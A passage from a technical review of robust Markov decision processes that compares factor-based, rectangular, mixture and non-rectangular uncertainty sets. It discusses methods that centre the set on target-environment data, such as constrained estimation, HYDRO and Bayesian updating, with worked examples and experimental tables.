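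Their smallest example has two states, one action and one factor, so both states have the same next-state distribution $w$. The factor-based set contains only pairs $(w, w)$, while the smallest s-rectangular set around it contains every pair $(w_1, w_2)$. Although the factor-based set is smaller, its worst case is not necessarily milder.

### Factor-based and s-rectangular policies compared

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the idea on two small problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out over eight stages. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who moves between five health states and may die. For each problem they approximately factorised the source kernel, using 12 factors for the machine and 8 for the patient. They then solved a robust version of each problem twice, first with a factor-based set and then with an s-rectangular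 set. A parameter $\tau$ limits how far any single probability can move.

They scaled returns so that the best policy for the source earns 100 there. They also ran each policy in 10,000 random environments near the source, drawn in two ways: with perturbations that have the factor structure, and with independent perturbations of each probability. With $\tau = 0.09$, the results were:

| | Machine, factor-based | Machine, s-rectangular | Patient, factor-based | Patient, s-rectangular |
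|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the source | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Worst case over the policy's own set | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Average return, factor-structured perturbations | 99.86 | 97.69 | 91.26 | 87.26 |
| Average return, independent perturbations | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

The factor-based policy did better in the source and in both kinds of random environment, and this also held at $\tau = 0.05$ and $0.07$. With independent perturbations, the gap was 6.5 to 8.8 points in the patient problem and less than 2 points in the machine problem.

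In the machine problem, however, the factor-based policy was identical to the best policy for the source at every $\tau$, so its advantage over the s-rectangular policy is that of a non-robust policy in environments close to the source. Goyal and Grand-Clement take this as a sign that robustness may be unnecessary in that problem. In the patient problem, the factor-based policy lost 7.08 points in the source at $\tau = 0.07$, while its worst case rose only from 41.74 to 42.29. All the random environments lie near the source, so these experiments measure how much performance is lost to caution under small shifts and include no distant target.

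The worst-case figures are not comparable across the two sets, because each policy faces its own adversary. In the patient problem, the s-rectangular policy has the higher worst case at every $\tau$. A subset cannot have a lower robust value than the set containing it, so the factor-based set must include some environments that the s-rectangular set leaves out. This is probably because the s-rectangular adversary has to divide one budget among the three doses, while the factor-based adversary can perturb all the factors fully.

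### A rectangular set with the same worst case

The two-state example with one factor shows why a smaller set need not be less pessimistic. Suppose the state Good gives a reward of 1 per step, the state Bad gives 0, and the probability $p$ of moving to Good is the same from either state but unknown, between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst case is $p = 0.5$. An adversary that can choose a separate $p$ for each state has a larger set but still chooses 0.5 in both, because landing in Good is better from either state.

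The same holds for every factor-based set. In the robust Bellman equation above, the factor that minimises $\sum_{s'} w(s')V(s')$ depends on the values $V$ but not on the current state or action. An adversary that could choose the factors separately at each state-action pair would therefore choose the same ones everywhere.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a general theorem. Call the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{U}$ its rectangular extension. For a compact set $\mathcal{U}$ and rewards that do not depend on the next state, these two statements are equivalent:

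- For every stationary policy, reward function, discount factor and starting distribution, the worst-case return over $\mathcal{U}$ equals the worst-case return over its rectangular extension.
- For every value function $V$, a single kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ minimises $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ at all states and actions at once.

When the condition holds, the two sets also have the same best stationary policy. If $\mathcal{U}$ is convex as well, no policy with memory can do better. Letting the adversary change the kernel over time does not affect a stationary policy's worst case. A parallel theorem gives the same results for s-rectangular extensions under a weaker condition.

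Every compact r-rectangular set meets the condition. Sets whose mixture weights also vary meet it if the weights vary independently at each state-action pair. If the weights vary independently across states but not across actions, the set has an s-rectangular equivalent. Hybrids that use factors at some states and an s-rectangular set at the others belong to this second group. The theorem does not cover the slippery floor, because $x=1$ is the worst value for the ramp and $x=0$ is the worst for the pallet, so no single kernel is worst for both.

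The equivalence depends on the assumption about rewards. Suppose two states A and B share one unknown probability $p$, between 0.2 and 0.8, that the next state is A, and that a step earns a reward of 1 only if the system stays where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in A, the worst shared $p$ is about 0.47, which gives a return of 4.99. In the rectangular extension the adversary picks $p = 0.2$ in A and $p = 0.8$ in B, so the system stays only a fifth of the time and the return is 2. The equivalence fails here because the reward for moving to A is 1 from A and 0 from B, so the two states do not share a worst factor. Rewards like these are why the general recursion requires a set whose convex hull is s-rectangular.

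Memory can help in such problems. Grand-Clément constructs an example with two states, two actions and a single factor, in which the best stationary policy has a worst-case return of $-\tfrac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$. For any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, a policy that adapts to an early transition does better, because every transition is evidence about the same factor.

### Where the reported gains come from

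In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, rewards depend only on the state and action, so the theorem applies fully. Their factor-based policies are also optimal for the rectangular extension of the factor-based set. The reported gains are consistent with this because the comparison used a different s-rectangular set, which they built separately around the source kernel.

The s-rectangular set gives the adversary a total budget of $\sqrt{SA}\,\tau$ at each state, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Against a deterministic policy, the adversary can use the whole budget on the chosen action. In the factor-based set, no next-state distribution can move by more than $\sqrt{S}\,\tau$. The s-rectangular set therefore allows up to 1.41 times as much change to the chosen action's next-state distribution in the machine problem, and up to 1.73 times as much in the patient problem,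 although the limit on each single probability can reduce the difference.

Even with equal budgets, factors narrow the set at each state-action pair. Suppose an action uses two factors with weight one half each. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0.2, and the worst state is worth 0. A total variation ball of radius 0.2 around the mixture lets the adversary move 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst, which cuts the expected value from 0.6 to 0.4. If each factor has its own ball of radius 0.2, the adversary can move only 0.1 from each of the two states, and the value falls to 0.48. A set that allowed the same distributions at each state-action pair, with no link between pairs, would also give 0.48.

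Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that such sets do not provide a distinct assessment of a policy, which undermines the original motive for them. The criticism is right about the links between states. Factors are still a convenient way to describe a narrower rectangular set, and they reduce the computation needed to solve the problem when there are fewer factors than state-action pairs.

### Restricting the direction of the change

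If the benefit lies in narrowing the set at each state and action, a designer can aim for that directly. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reverse the roles of the known and unknown parts. The designer knows $d$ possible next-state distributions for each state-action pair, called basis modes and written $\phi_i(\cdot \mid s,a)$, but not the weights $\theta$ with which the environment mixes them:

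$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, \phi_i(\cdot \mid s,a) \;:\; D(\theta, \theta^0) \le \rho \Big\}$$

Here $\theta^0$ denotes the source weights, $D$ is a distance such as total variation, and $\rho$ is the radius. The ball is defined around the weights instead of the kernel, so the set contains only mixtures of the modes.

Such a set can avoid the loss in the one-step example from earlier sections, in which the target replaces Good, worth 1, with Fine, worth 0.9. Suppose the designer knows that the risky action has two modes. One leads to Good with probability 0.9, the other leads to Fine with probability 0.9, and both otherwise lead to Bad. The source uses only the Good mode. Even at the largest radius, $\rho = 1$, the worst kernel in the set is the Fine mode, so the risky action has a worst-case value of 0.81, against 0.6 for the safe action. The robust policy therefore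 takes the risky action and loses nothing in the target, whereas with a total variation ball of radius 0.9 around the source kernel it took the safe action and lost 0.21.

The outcome depends entirely on which modes the designer lists. If the designer adds a mode in which Good becomes Bad, the risky action's worst case at $\rho = 1$ falls to 0 and the policy returns to the safe action. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the set's size and shape depend on the modes, and show that a designer can choose modes that reproduce the ordinary (s,a)-rectangular ball.

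They illustrate the narrowing with three next states and two modes of equal weight. With $\rho = 1/8$ in total variation, the possible distributions form a short line segment. The smallest total variation ball around the same centre that covers the segment has a radius of 0.1. This ball is two-dimensional, and most of it corresponds to no mixture of the modes. They also compare their sets with factor-based ones, which the finite-horizon literature calls d-rectangular. Neither model contains the other, so they give an example in which the factor-based set has to be larger, but no general ranking.

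The set is a product over state-action pairs, so it is rectangular, and the adversary can use different weights at each pair. With a dry mode and a wet mode for the floor, it could still choose wet for the ramp and dry for the pallet. Liu and Xu gain dynamic programming in return. For total variation, their bound on the gap to the best robust policy is of order

$$\frac{d\,H^2\,C}{\sqrt{K}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ the number of recorded trajectories and $C$ a measure of how well the data cover the best robust policy. The number of states does not appear. Their main algorithm relies on a planning step that has no efficient implementation, so they also give two practical approximations. In experiments, the resulting policies withstood changes to the environment better than policies from non-robust algorithms. That comparison supports robustness in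 general, but a test of the shape needs a rectangular ball as the baseline.

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, use a different method to exclude implausible changes in bandits, which are one-step decision problems. They object that a ball around the training distribution can include negative ages or unrealistically large changes in how patients respond. The designer instead supplies a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others. Each variable is then a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the set contains every model whose weights and noise lie within given ranges. These ranges can come from fitting the equations to separate groups in the data, such as different cities.

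Avery and colleagues found that this method gave more accurate evaluations than the traditional approaches, and that its advantage grew with the range of possible mechanisms. The learned policy was optimal when the model was well enough specified. The method assumes that the designer has correctly identified the causes of every uncertain variable, which Avery and colleagues call their strongest assumption. Ranges fitted to past groups cover only the kinds of differences found between those groups, and the target may differ in other ways.

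### Sets that link states in any way

Linking states, as in the slippery-floor example, requires a set that the equivalence theorem does not cover. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) allows any convex compact set of parameters $\xi$, with a transition kernel $P^\xi$ that is affine in $\xi$. The slipperiness $x$ is a parameter of this kind. This parameterization can also rule out some transitions or require several to have the same probability.

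The argument for non-rectangular uncertainty sets is statistical. As data accumulate, the smallest confidence region for the true kernel approaches an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate. A rectangular region must also include the corners where all the errors take their worst values together, which rarely happens when the errors are independent.

An ellipsoidal set can be much less conservative than a rectangular one with the same coverage. Suppose a return depends equally on 100 probabilities, each estimated from separate data, and an error of one standard error in any of them changes the return by one unit. A rectangular region that contains all the true values with probability 0.95 must allow each an error of about 3.5 standard errors. The adversary can use all these errors at once, lowering the return by about 350 units. An ellipsoid with the same coverage limits the loss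 to about 110 units. The actual loss exceeds 16 units only 5% of the time, so even the ellipsoid is far more conservative than a 95% guarantee for this one return requires, as critics of confidence regions would expect.

This calculation applies to sampling error. A shift between source and target is not a collection of independent random errors, so the calculation does not show that a non-rectangular set suits it better. For environment shift, the case for a non-rectangular set rests on physical knowledge, such as the fact that the same floor lies under both the ramp and the pallet.

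The drawback is computational. Finding even one policy's worst-case return is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a general non-rectangular polyhedron. Li and colleagues infer that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the problem size and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. They think the best realistic running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Ordinary value iteration does not avoid the difficulty, because it solves the problem for the set's s-rectangular extension and so returns an over-conservative policy.

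They offer three algorithms. The first finds the worst kernel for a given policy by taking gradient steps with added random noise, which lets it leave local optima and reach the global optimum, but it is slow. The second is fast but approximate, and its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. The third searches for the policy itself and needs a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. Their guarantee of a global optimum covers only stationary policies, although a policy with memory may do better on a non-rectangular set. In their experiments, the first algorithm's running time was competitive with that of leading deterministic methods on rectangular sets. Running times do not measure how much return the linked sets recover in a target environment.

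Finding a policy's worst-case return can be much easier when few parameters are unknown. With one unknown parameter $x$, a designer can compute the return at 100 values of $x$ and take the lowest, but using 100 values for each of five parameters would mean computing it at ten billion points.

Another manageable kind of uncertainty set limits how many states can be bad at once. If at most one step of the ramp-and-pallet route can fall from 0.95 to 0.65, the worst return is $0.95 \times 0.65 = 0.6175$, compared with 0.4225 if both can. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe a general version, k-rectangular sets, in which knowing the transitions out of some states leaves at most $k$ possibilities for the rest. For problems with a fixed number of steps, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy by adding a record of past transitions to the state. The algorithm requires the decision-maker to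 observe the transition probabilities along the way, which a robot on an unfamiliar floor usually cannot do.

Linked sets also fail when the link is wrong. Suppose the designer trusts the floor model and chooses the ramp-and-pallet route because its worst-case return is 0.6175. If the real floor is fully slippery and the pallet is also heavier than any simulated one, the push may succeed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.95. The route's return would then be 0.39, compared with 0.5 for the alternative chosen using the rectangular set.

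## The case for centring the set on target data

In the one-step example, the risky action remained the better choice with a ball of radius 0.1 around the target kernel, but not with a ball of radius 0.9 around the source kernel. Drawing the smaller ball requires knowing the target kernel, and Awad and colleagues propose estimating it. Their learner estimates the kernel from a small batch of transitions recorded in the target and side information that relates the target to the source. It then computes the robust policy for an uncertainty set centred on that estimate. If the estimate is closer to the target than the source is, a smaller radius is enough to contain the target.

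Centring the set on target data also means that the radius only has to cover the error of the estimate. This error shrinks as target data accumulate, so the arguments for small sets become relevant again. However, the designer must collect data in the target environment before the policy runs there, and the side information must be correct.

### Estimating the target kernel

Let $N(s,a,s')$ be the number of times the target data contain a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. For each state-action pair, Awad and colleagues choose the distribution

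$$\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \arg\max_{q} \sum_{s'} N(s,a,s') \log q(s') \quad \text{subject to } q \text{ agreeing with the side information}$$

This is constrained maximum likelihood. The sum is largest for the distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable, and the constraint rules out distributions that contradict what the designer already knows. Without the constraint, the estimate equals the observed frequencies. If a state-action pair never appears in the data, the estimator defaults to either the source distribution or a uniform one.

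Suppose the simulated ramp has a success probability of 0.95 and the real one 0.8. The designer does not know the real figure but knows that it lies within 0.2 of the simulated one, so it must be at least 0.75. In ten real attempts the robot succeeds six times. The observed frequency of 0.6 is further from the real probability than the simulator's figure is, but applying the constraint raises the estimate to 0.75. A ball around this estimate needs a radius of only 0.05 to contain the real ramp, compared with 0.15 for a ball around the simulator.

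However, the designer does not know that the error is 0.05. From the side information alone, the real probability could be anywhere between 0.75 and 1, so it could be up to 0.25 from the estimate but no more than 0.2 from the simulator. In general, if the target and the estimate both lie within $d$ of the source, they can be up to $2d$ apart, as Awad and colleagues note in an appendix, whereas the source is never more than $d$ from the target. A distance limit alone therefore cannot guarantee that the estimate is a better centre than the source, so that guarantee has to come from the samples.

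If the limit is wrong, collecting more data won't correct the error. Suppose the designer believes that the real ramp's success probability is within 0.1 of the simulated one, but it is actually 0.7. The estimate then never falls below 0.85. The designer can watch for this by comparing the estimate with the observed frequencies. If the frequencies settle well outside the allowed range as the data grow, the side information is probably false.

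### Four kinds of side information

Awad and colleagues consider four main constraints. In the table, $P^0$ is the source distribution for the state-action pair.

| Side information | Constraint | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $D(q, P^0) \le d$, in total variation or Wasserstein distance | The floor's maker guarantees its friction to within a stated tolerance |
| Moment | The averages of chosen features under $q$ and $P^0$ differ by at most $\beta$ | A log shows how far a pallet slides on average, but not the individual slides |
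| Density ratio | $q(s') \le B\,P^0(s')$ for every next state | Accident records show that robots topple at most four times as often as in simulation |
| Low-dimensional structure | $q$ belongs to a family with $\mathsf{d}$ parameters, of which all but $\mathsf{d}_0$ equal the source's | The robot is the same, but its load has an unknown weight and position |

A designer can use physical tolerances to limit the distance between source and target. Suppose the next state is a function of the current state, the action and some physical parameters, plus noise. If the parameters can be off by at most $\varepsilon$, and a unit change in them moves the next state by at most $L_\theta$, the Wasserstein distance is at most $L_\theta \varepsilon$. On a grid whose states are at least $m$ apart, the total variation distance is at most $L_\theta\varepsilon/m$. For example, if friction is known to within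 0.05 and a unit change in it moves the robot's stopping point by 2 metres, the Wasserstein limit is 0.1 metres. With grid cells half a metre apart, the total variation limit is 0.2. With cells 10 centimetres apart it is 1, which every distribution satisfies, so on a fine enough grid the same tolerance gives no useful limit on total variation.

Knowing the mean improves the estimates of some outcomes' probabilities more than others. Suppose a pallet slides 0, 1 or 2 metres with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the designer knows that the mean is exactly 1 metre. Awad and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. In this example, knowing the mean lowers the bound by two thirds for the probabilities of 0 and 2 metres, because it forces them to be equal, but does not lower it for the probability of 1 metre. This calculation assumes that the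 designer knows the mean exactly, whereas the estimator requires only a range for it. With enough data, the estimate settles inside that range and the constraint has no further effect.

Like a Kullback–Leibler ball, a density-ratio limit excludes next states that the source never reaches, such as Fine in the one-step example. Awad and colleagues suggest adding small probabilities to the source first. If the source then reaches Fine one time in a million, $B$ has to be 900,000 for the set to include the target, and a limit that high excludes almost nothing.

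The strongest theoretical results rely on low-dimensional structure, which reduces the number of quantities the learner has to estimate. In the loaded robot example, the wheels and motors are the same in source and target, and only the load's weight and position are unknown, so $\mathsf{d}_0 = 2$. But the estimator fits each state-action pair separately, so attempts at the ramp do not improve the estimate for the corridor, even though the same load affects both.

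An appendix uses the Wasserstein distance based on differences in value, under which the shift from Good to Fine is only 0.09. If the source and target are within $\beta$ of each other in this distance, the loss relative to the best robust policy for the target is at most $4\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$. More data does not shrink this bound, and the proof gives a bound half as large for a ball around the source. That ball needs no target samples. The distance also depends on values in the target, which the designer does not know. Awad and colleagues substitute values from the source and multiply the bound by the largest ratio of value differences under the estimated set to those in the source. That ratio is infinite if two states have the same value in the source but different values under the estimated set.

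### From estimation error to lost return

Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between $\hat P$ and the target kernel over all state-action pairs. Let $\mathcal{U}^T$ be a ball around the target kernel, with the same radius as the learner's ball, and let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, Awad and colleagues prove that

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}^T} R(\pi, P) \;-\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}^T} R(\hat\pi, P) \;\le\; \frac{4\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

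The proof first fixes a policy and moves the centre of the ball from the target to the estimate. In the formula with the single number $\alpha$, the centre affects the worst case only through the expected capped value of the next state. No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the worst case changes by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in one step. Summing the discounted changes over all steps gives $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The learner may overrate its chosen policy by this much and underrate the best one by the same amount, which doubles the bound to $4\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

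The bound is informative only for very accurate estimates. At $\gamma = 0.95$ no return can exceed 20, so the bound of $1600\,\delta$ is uninformative once $\delta$ exceeds 0.0125. This is partly because the proof is loose. The worst case depends on the range of the values rather than their size, and using the range gives $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, which reaches 20 at $\delta \approx 0.026$. Even that accuracy is hard to reach, since for a ramp that succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error of the observed frequency is still 0.0126 after 1,000 attempts.

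Because $\delta$ is a maximum, the least-observed state-action pair can determine it. If one pair is missing from the data and the estimator uses the source distribution there, $\delta$ is at least the full shift at that pair. The bound would then be useless, even though the policy might be excellent if it never visits the pair. The assumption of $n$ samples for every pair rules out this case.

The left-hand side of the inequality is also not quite the lost return, except when the radius is zero. It compares the learned policy with the best robust policy for a ball around the target, and that robust policy may itself be too cautious for the target. A bound on the lost return follows from the earlier argument about proxies that never overestimate. If a ball of radius $\sigma$ contains the target, every kernel in it lies within $2\sigma$ of the target, so its pessimism about the best policy,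 and therefore the lost return, is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The guaranteed limit on the loss holds wherever the set is centred, and halving the radius halves the limit. This is the most direct argument for moving the centre, although at $\gamma=0.95$ the limit is informative only for radii below about 0.026.

To use a smaller radius safely, the designer needs to know how small it can be. For low-dimensional structure, Awad and colleagues show that the ball contains the target with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ if its radius is

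$$R_n = L\,C_0 \sqrt{\frac{\mathsf{d}_0}{n}}$$

Here $L$ bounds how quickly the next-state distribution changes with the parameters, and $C_0$ depends on the confidence level and on how informative each sample is about the parameters. A designer might derive $L$ from a physical model. The theorem shows that a suitable $C_0$ exists but gives no way to calculate it, so the formula describes how the radius shrinks but cannot be used to compute its value.

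The rate for the radius is uncertain, because the lemma gives $\sqrt{\mathsf{d}_0/n}$ while an appendix to the same paper gives $\mathsf{d}_0/\sqrt n$. The appendix's rate is safer because the paper's assumption measures parameter error as the sum of absolute errors, and the sum of $\mathsf{d}_0$ errors of size $1/\sqrt n$ grows in proportion to $\mathsf{d}_0$. Reducing the free parameters from 4 to 2 shrinks the radius by 29% under the lemma's rate and by half under the appendix's. The theorem on the remaining loss, $R_n/(1-\gamma)^2$, also omits the factor of 4 in the evaluation bound used in its proof.

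### Six tasks with altered dynamics

Awad and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning problems. Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi use small grids. Cart-pole, Acrobot and Pendulum are control problems with continuous states, which the researchers divided into 144 to 240 discrete ones.

The tasks have familiar names but unusual dynamics. In the grid tasks, the agent moves in the intended direction, in the opposite one, or to any other state at random, and the probabilities differ between source and target. The taxi moves as intended about 33% of the time in the source and 16% in the target, where it goes the opposite way 64% of the time. In the control tasks, random transitions replace the physics. Each state-action pair leads to two randomly chosen states with probabilities of about 0.1 and 0.4 in the source, which swap in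 the target, and the remaining half is spread over all the other states. The paper's transition probabilities imply these distances:

| Task | States | Shift between source and target (TV) | Radius of the source-centred ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 16 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Cliff Walking | 38 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Taxi | 108 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cart-pole | 240 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Acrobot | 144 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
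| Pendulum | 240 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The researchers trained policies with a radius of 0 and with a radius of 0.1 around the estimate. They scored the radius-0 policies by their value in the target and the radius-0.1 policies by their worst-case value over a ball of radius 0.1 around the target, averaged over all states. Each result is the mean of 20 runs, with sample sizes from 1 to 10,000. The paper describes these sizes as samples per state-action pair, but it also describes drawing $N$ pairs at random, which would give each of cart-pole's 480 pairs about 21 samples at the largest size.

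The results appear as curves without a table of returns. On cart-pole, every kind of side information improved on the observed frequencies alone. Starting the unconstrained estimator from the source kernel did not close the gap, so the improvement came from the constraints rather than a better starting point. The best variant, which used a separate density-ratio limit for each next state, also outperformed fitted Q-iteration and Q-learning, which used only target data, and two transfer methods that used data from both environments. The other five tasks followed the same pattern.

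The comparison most relevant to over-conservatism is with a ball around the source. Its radius at each state-action pair was 0.1 plus the true distance to the target, just enough to cover the ball used for testing. Its policies performed poorly, partly because a large radius narrows the range of values across states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of any two states differ by at most 2.5 at a radius of 0.4 and by at most 1.5 at a radius of 0.67, whatever the discount factor. The policy can therefore gain little by planning more than two or three steps ahead.

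This comparison does not isolate the effect of the centre, because the estimate-centred policies used target data and the source-centred one did not. A learner with target data and good side information did much better than one given only the distance to the target, but the experiment does not measure how much of that improvement would remain with an ordinary guess about the shift.

That question is important because the researchers set the constraints from the target itself. The distance limit was the exact distance between the source and target kernels at each pair, and the moment limit was the exact difference in averages. The best variant had even more information. Its limit on the density ratio was the true ratio plus one, so for each next state

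$$q(s') \;\le\; \Big( \frac{P^T(s')}{P^0(s')} + 1 \Big) P^0(s') \;=\; P^T(s') + P^0(s')$$

The constraint capped the estimated probability of each next state at its true target probability, $P^T(s')$, plus its source probability. On cart-pole, a typical next state has a true probability of about 0.002. If it turns up once in ten samples, plain counting gives it 0.1, but the constraint allows at most 0.004. Nobody in a real deployment would have these caps, because someone who knew $P^T(s')$ for every state would have no need to estimate it. One of the competing methods also had privileged information, the true importance weights, but the others had none.

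The low-dimensional test used a version of cart-pole with a four-parameter model, in which source and target shared two parameters. An estimator that knew which two were shared had a consistently smaller loss than one with no side information. This was closer to practice in one respect, since a real designer might well know which parts of a robot have changed, but the model family was also exactly right by construction.

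Awad and colleagues also compared the measured loss on Frozen Lake with the bound $4\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The loss stayed below the bound at every sample size, and both fell as the data grew. A bound this loose is hard to violate, so the test supports the predicted trend more than the predicted size of the loss.

### Filling out a small dataset with simulator samples

An uncertainty set can still be useful when the estimate is good enough to plan on, because the target may change after the data are recorded. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2026) found that policies trained on combined source and target data were fragile when the dynamics changed during testing. A ball around the target estimate can guard against such changes, and its radius has to cover only those changes and the remaining estimation error.

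Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) centre the uncertainty set on the target in *Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They start from robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which uses only recorded target transitions to train neural networks on the robust Bellman equation for a total variation ball around the target kernel. RFQI's performance dropped sharply when they gave it less data. Their algorithm, HYDRO, keeps the ball around the target and uses a simulator to make up for the missing data.

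Simulator transitions come from the wrong kernel, and adding them to the target data without selection did not help RFQI and sometimes made it worse. HYDRO therefore selects them:

1. It trains several models of the target's dynamics on the target data.
2. It runs the current policy in the simulator and discards any transition for which the models disagree too much. The threshold is a fraction, set by the designer, of their largest disagreement on the target data.
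3. For each remaining transition, it estimates the gap between the simulator's expected next-state value and the worst-case one over the ball:

$$\Lambda(s,a) = \Big| \sum_{s'} P^0(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \;-\; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big|$$

4. It samples transitions with probability proportional to $1/(1+\Lambda)$ and trains on the highest-scoring ones. It applies the ordinary Bellman equation to simulator transitions and the robust one to target transitions.

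The third step gives higher scores to simulators that resemble the worst case in the ball, even over an exact copy of the target. Suppose the real ramp succeeds with probability 0.95, so that its worst case at a radius of 0.1 is 85, as before. A simulated ramp that succeeds with probability 0.85 has a gap of 0 and a score of 1, while a perfect simulation of the real ramp has a gap of 10 and a score of 0.09. This makes sense because HYDRO treats simulator transitions as if the adversary had already altered them. A transition that is as bad as the worst case can be used directly in the ordinary Bellman equation, but one from an exact copy would make the policy too optimistic about the worst case.

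A theorem supports this rule. For any policy, the robust value around the target is at least the simulator return minus two penalties. One depends on the error in the estimated centre, and the other is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average gap. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99, so even modest gaps weaken the guarantee.

The experiments used a two-legged runner, a walker and a hopper from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each algorithm had 100,000 recorded target transitions, a tenth of the standard dataset. HYDRO's simulator differed from the target in one part of the robot's body (single) or in several (multiple). Le Pham Van and colleagues then changed physical properties such as gravity or the stiffness of a joint and measured the returns, averaged over 30 runs. PQL is an offline method without an uncertainty set.

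| Change at test time | RFQI, full data | RFQI, a tenth | PQL | HYDRO, single | HYDRO, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, front joint stiffness | 5332 | 4016 | 3644 | 4781 | 4456 |
| Runner, back actuator range | 4866 | 4264 | 3508 | 4399 | 4480 |
| Walker, gravity | 3150 | 3062 | 2865 | 3273 | 3225 |
| Walker, foot joint stiffness | 2871 | 2056 | 2710 | 2790 | 2652 |
| Hopper, gravity | 1316 | 1374 | 920 | 1551 | 1858 |
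| Hopper, leg joint stiffness | 1804 | 1769 | 1823 | 1814 | 1933 |

The better version of HYDRO outperformed RFQI given the same data by 5% to 36%, and on three of the six tests it outperformed RFQI given ten times as much target data. Another method that also combines a simulator with target data, but without an uncertainty set, did far worse on every test.

HYDRO's advantage over PQL is less consistent. On the last two joint-stiffness tests, one version of HYDRO did slightly worse than PQL and the other slightly better. On the walker's foot joint, RFQI with scarce data scored 24% below PQL, so adding an uncertainty set can greatly reduce performance when the dataset is small, even if the set is centred on the target. HYDRO recovered that loss by adding data while keeping the uncertainty set the same.

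Removing either the disagreement filter or the priority sampling reduced performance, as did replacing the gap with a measure that compares the simulator with the target rather than with the worst case. Le Pham Van and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on an estimated target model. The filter adds another limitation because it discards simulator transitions where the target models disagree. These models are likely to disagree most in situations that the target data do not cover, which is where simulator data would otherwise help most.

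HYDRO needs no distance limit or other side information about the shift, unlike the estimator of Awad and colleagues. Its experiments do not directly test the case for re-centring, because none of the baselines used a ball around the simulator. The results support the narrower conclusion that simulator data can replace some of the target data that a target-centred ball requires.

### Updating the set while the policy runs

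Both of these methods learn from a fixed batch of target data. An older approach lets the policy collect the data itself and moves the set as it learns. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start with a Dirichlet prior over the next-state distributions of each state-action pair. After each episode they update the posterior and centre a new ball on its mean. They wanted to shrink the radius too, but recomputing it as the dataset changed took too much computation, so they kept it fixed.

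Moving the centre is not enough if the policy avoids actions with uncertain values. A robot that avoids the ramp because of its estimated risk collects no data showing that the ramp has dried. Derman and colleagues therefore add an exploration bonus. For each action, they compute an upper bound $w$ on the posterior variance of its robust value, multiply $\sqrt{w}$ by a standard normal random number, and add the result to the robust value. The policy picks the action with the highest total. In a small problem, an action's own contribution to $w$ is inversely proportional to the number of times the policy has tried it, so the policy explores less as it learns.

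Derman and colleagues first tested the updating method on a problem with seven states, in which a safe action earns 0.14. Three other actions earn either 1 or nothing, and the researchers set the probability of earning 1 to 0.001, then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. A robust policy with a fixed set covering all these possibilities always takes the safe action. That is right when the probability is 0.001 or 0.1, but it gives up most of the available reward when the probability is 0.8 or 0.9. Over 10 runs, the updating method handled the changes better than a similar exploring method without an uncertainty set. Derman and colleagues judged the fixed robust policy overly conservative.

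A posterior that gives all past data equal weight adapts slowly to such changes. Suppose the learner has tried a risky action 1,000 times while its success probability was 0.001, and the probability then rises to 0.8. Ignoring the prior, the learner needs about 211 more attempts before the estimated probability passes 0.14 and the risky action looks better than the safe one. With a total variation radius of 0.1 around the estimate, it needs about 427. Until then, only the bonus leads the policy to try the risky action.

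The larger experiments used a different algorithm, DQN-URBE, because solving a new robust problem after every episode was too slow. DQN-URBE approximates the robust values with a neural network, keeps the exploration bonus and leaves the uncertainty set fixed. In one test, a rover had to cross a 10-by-10 grid, and each step towards the goal had a small probability of ending the run, set to 0.005 in training. The uncertainty sets contained 15 failure probabilities drawn from between 0 and 1. An ordinary robust network never reached the goal, even at the training probability. DQN-URBE reached it at that probability and also at 0.2, where Derman and colleagues found it more robust than the method that explores without an uncertainty set.

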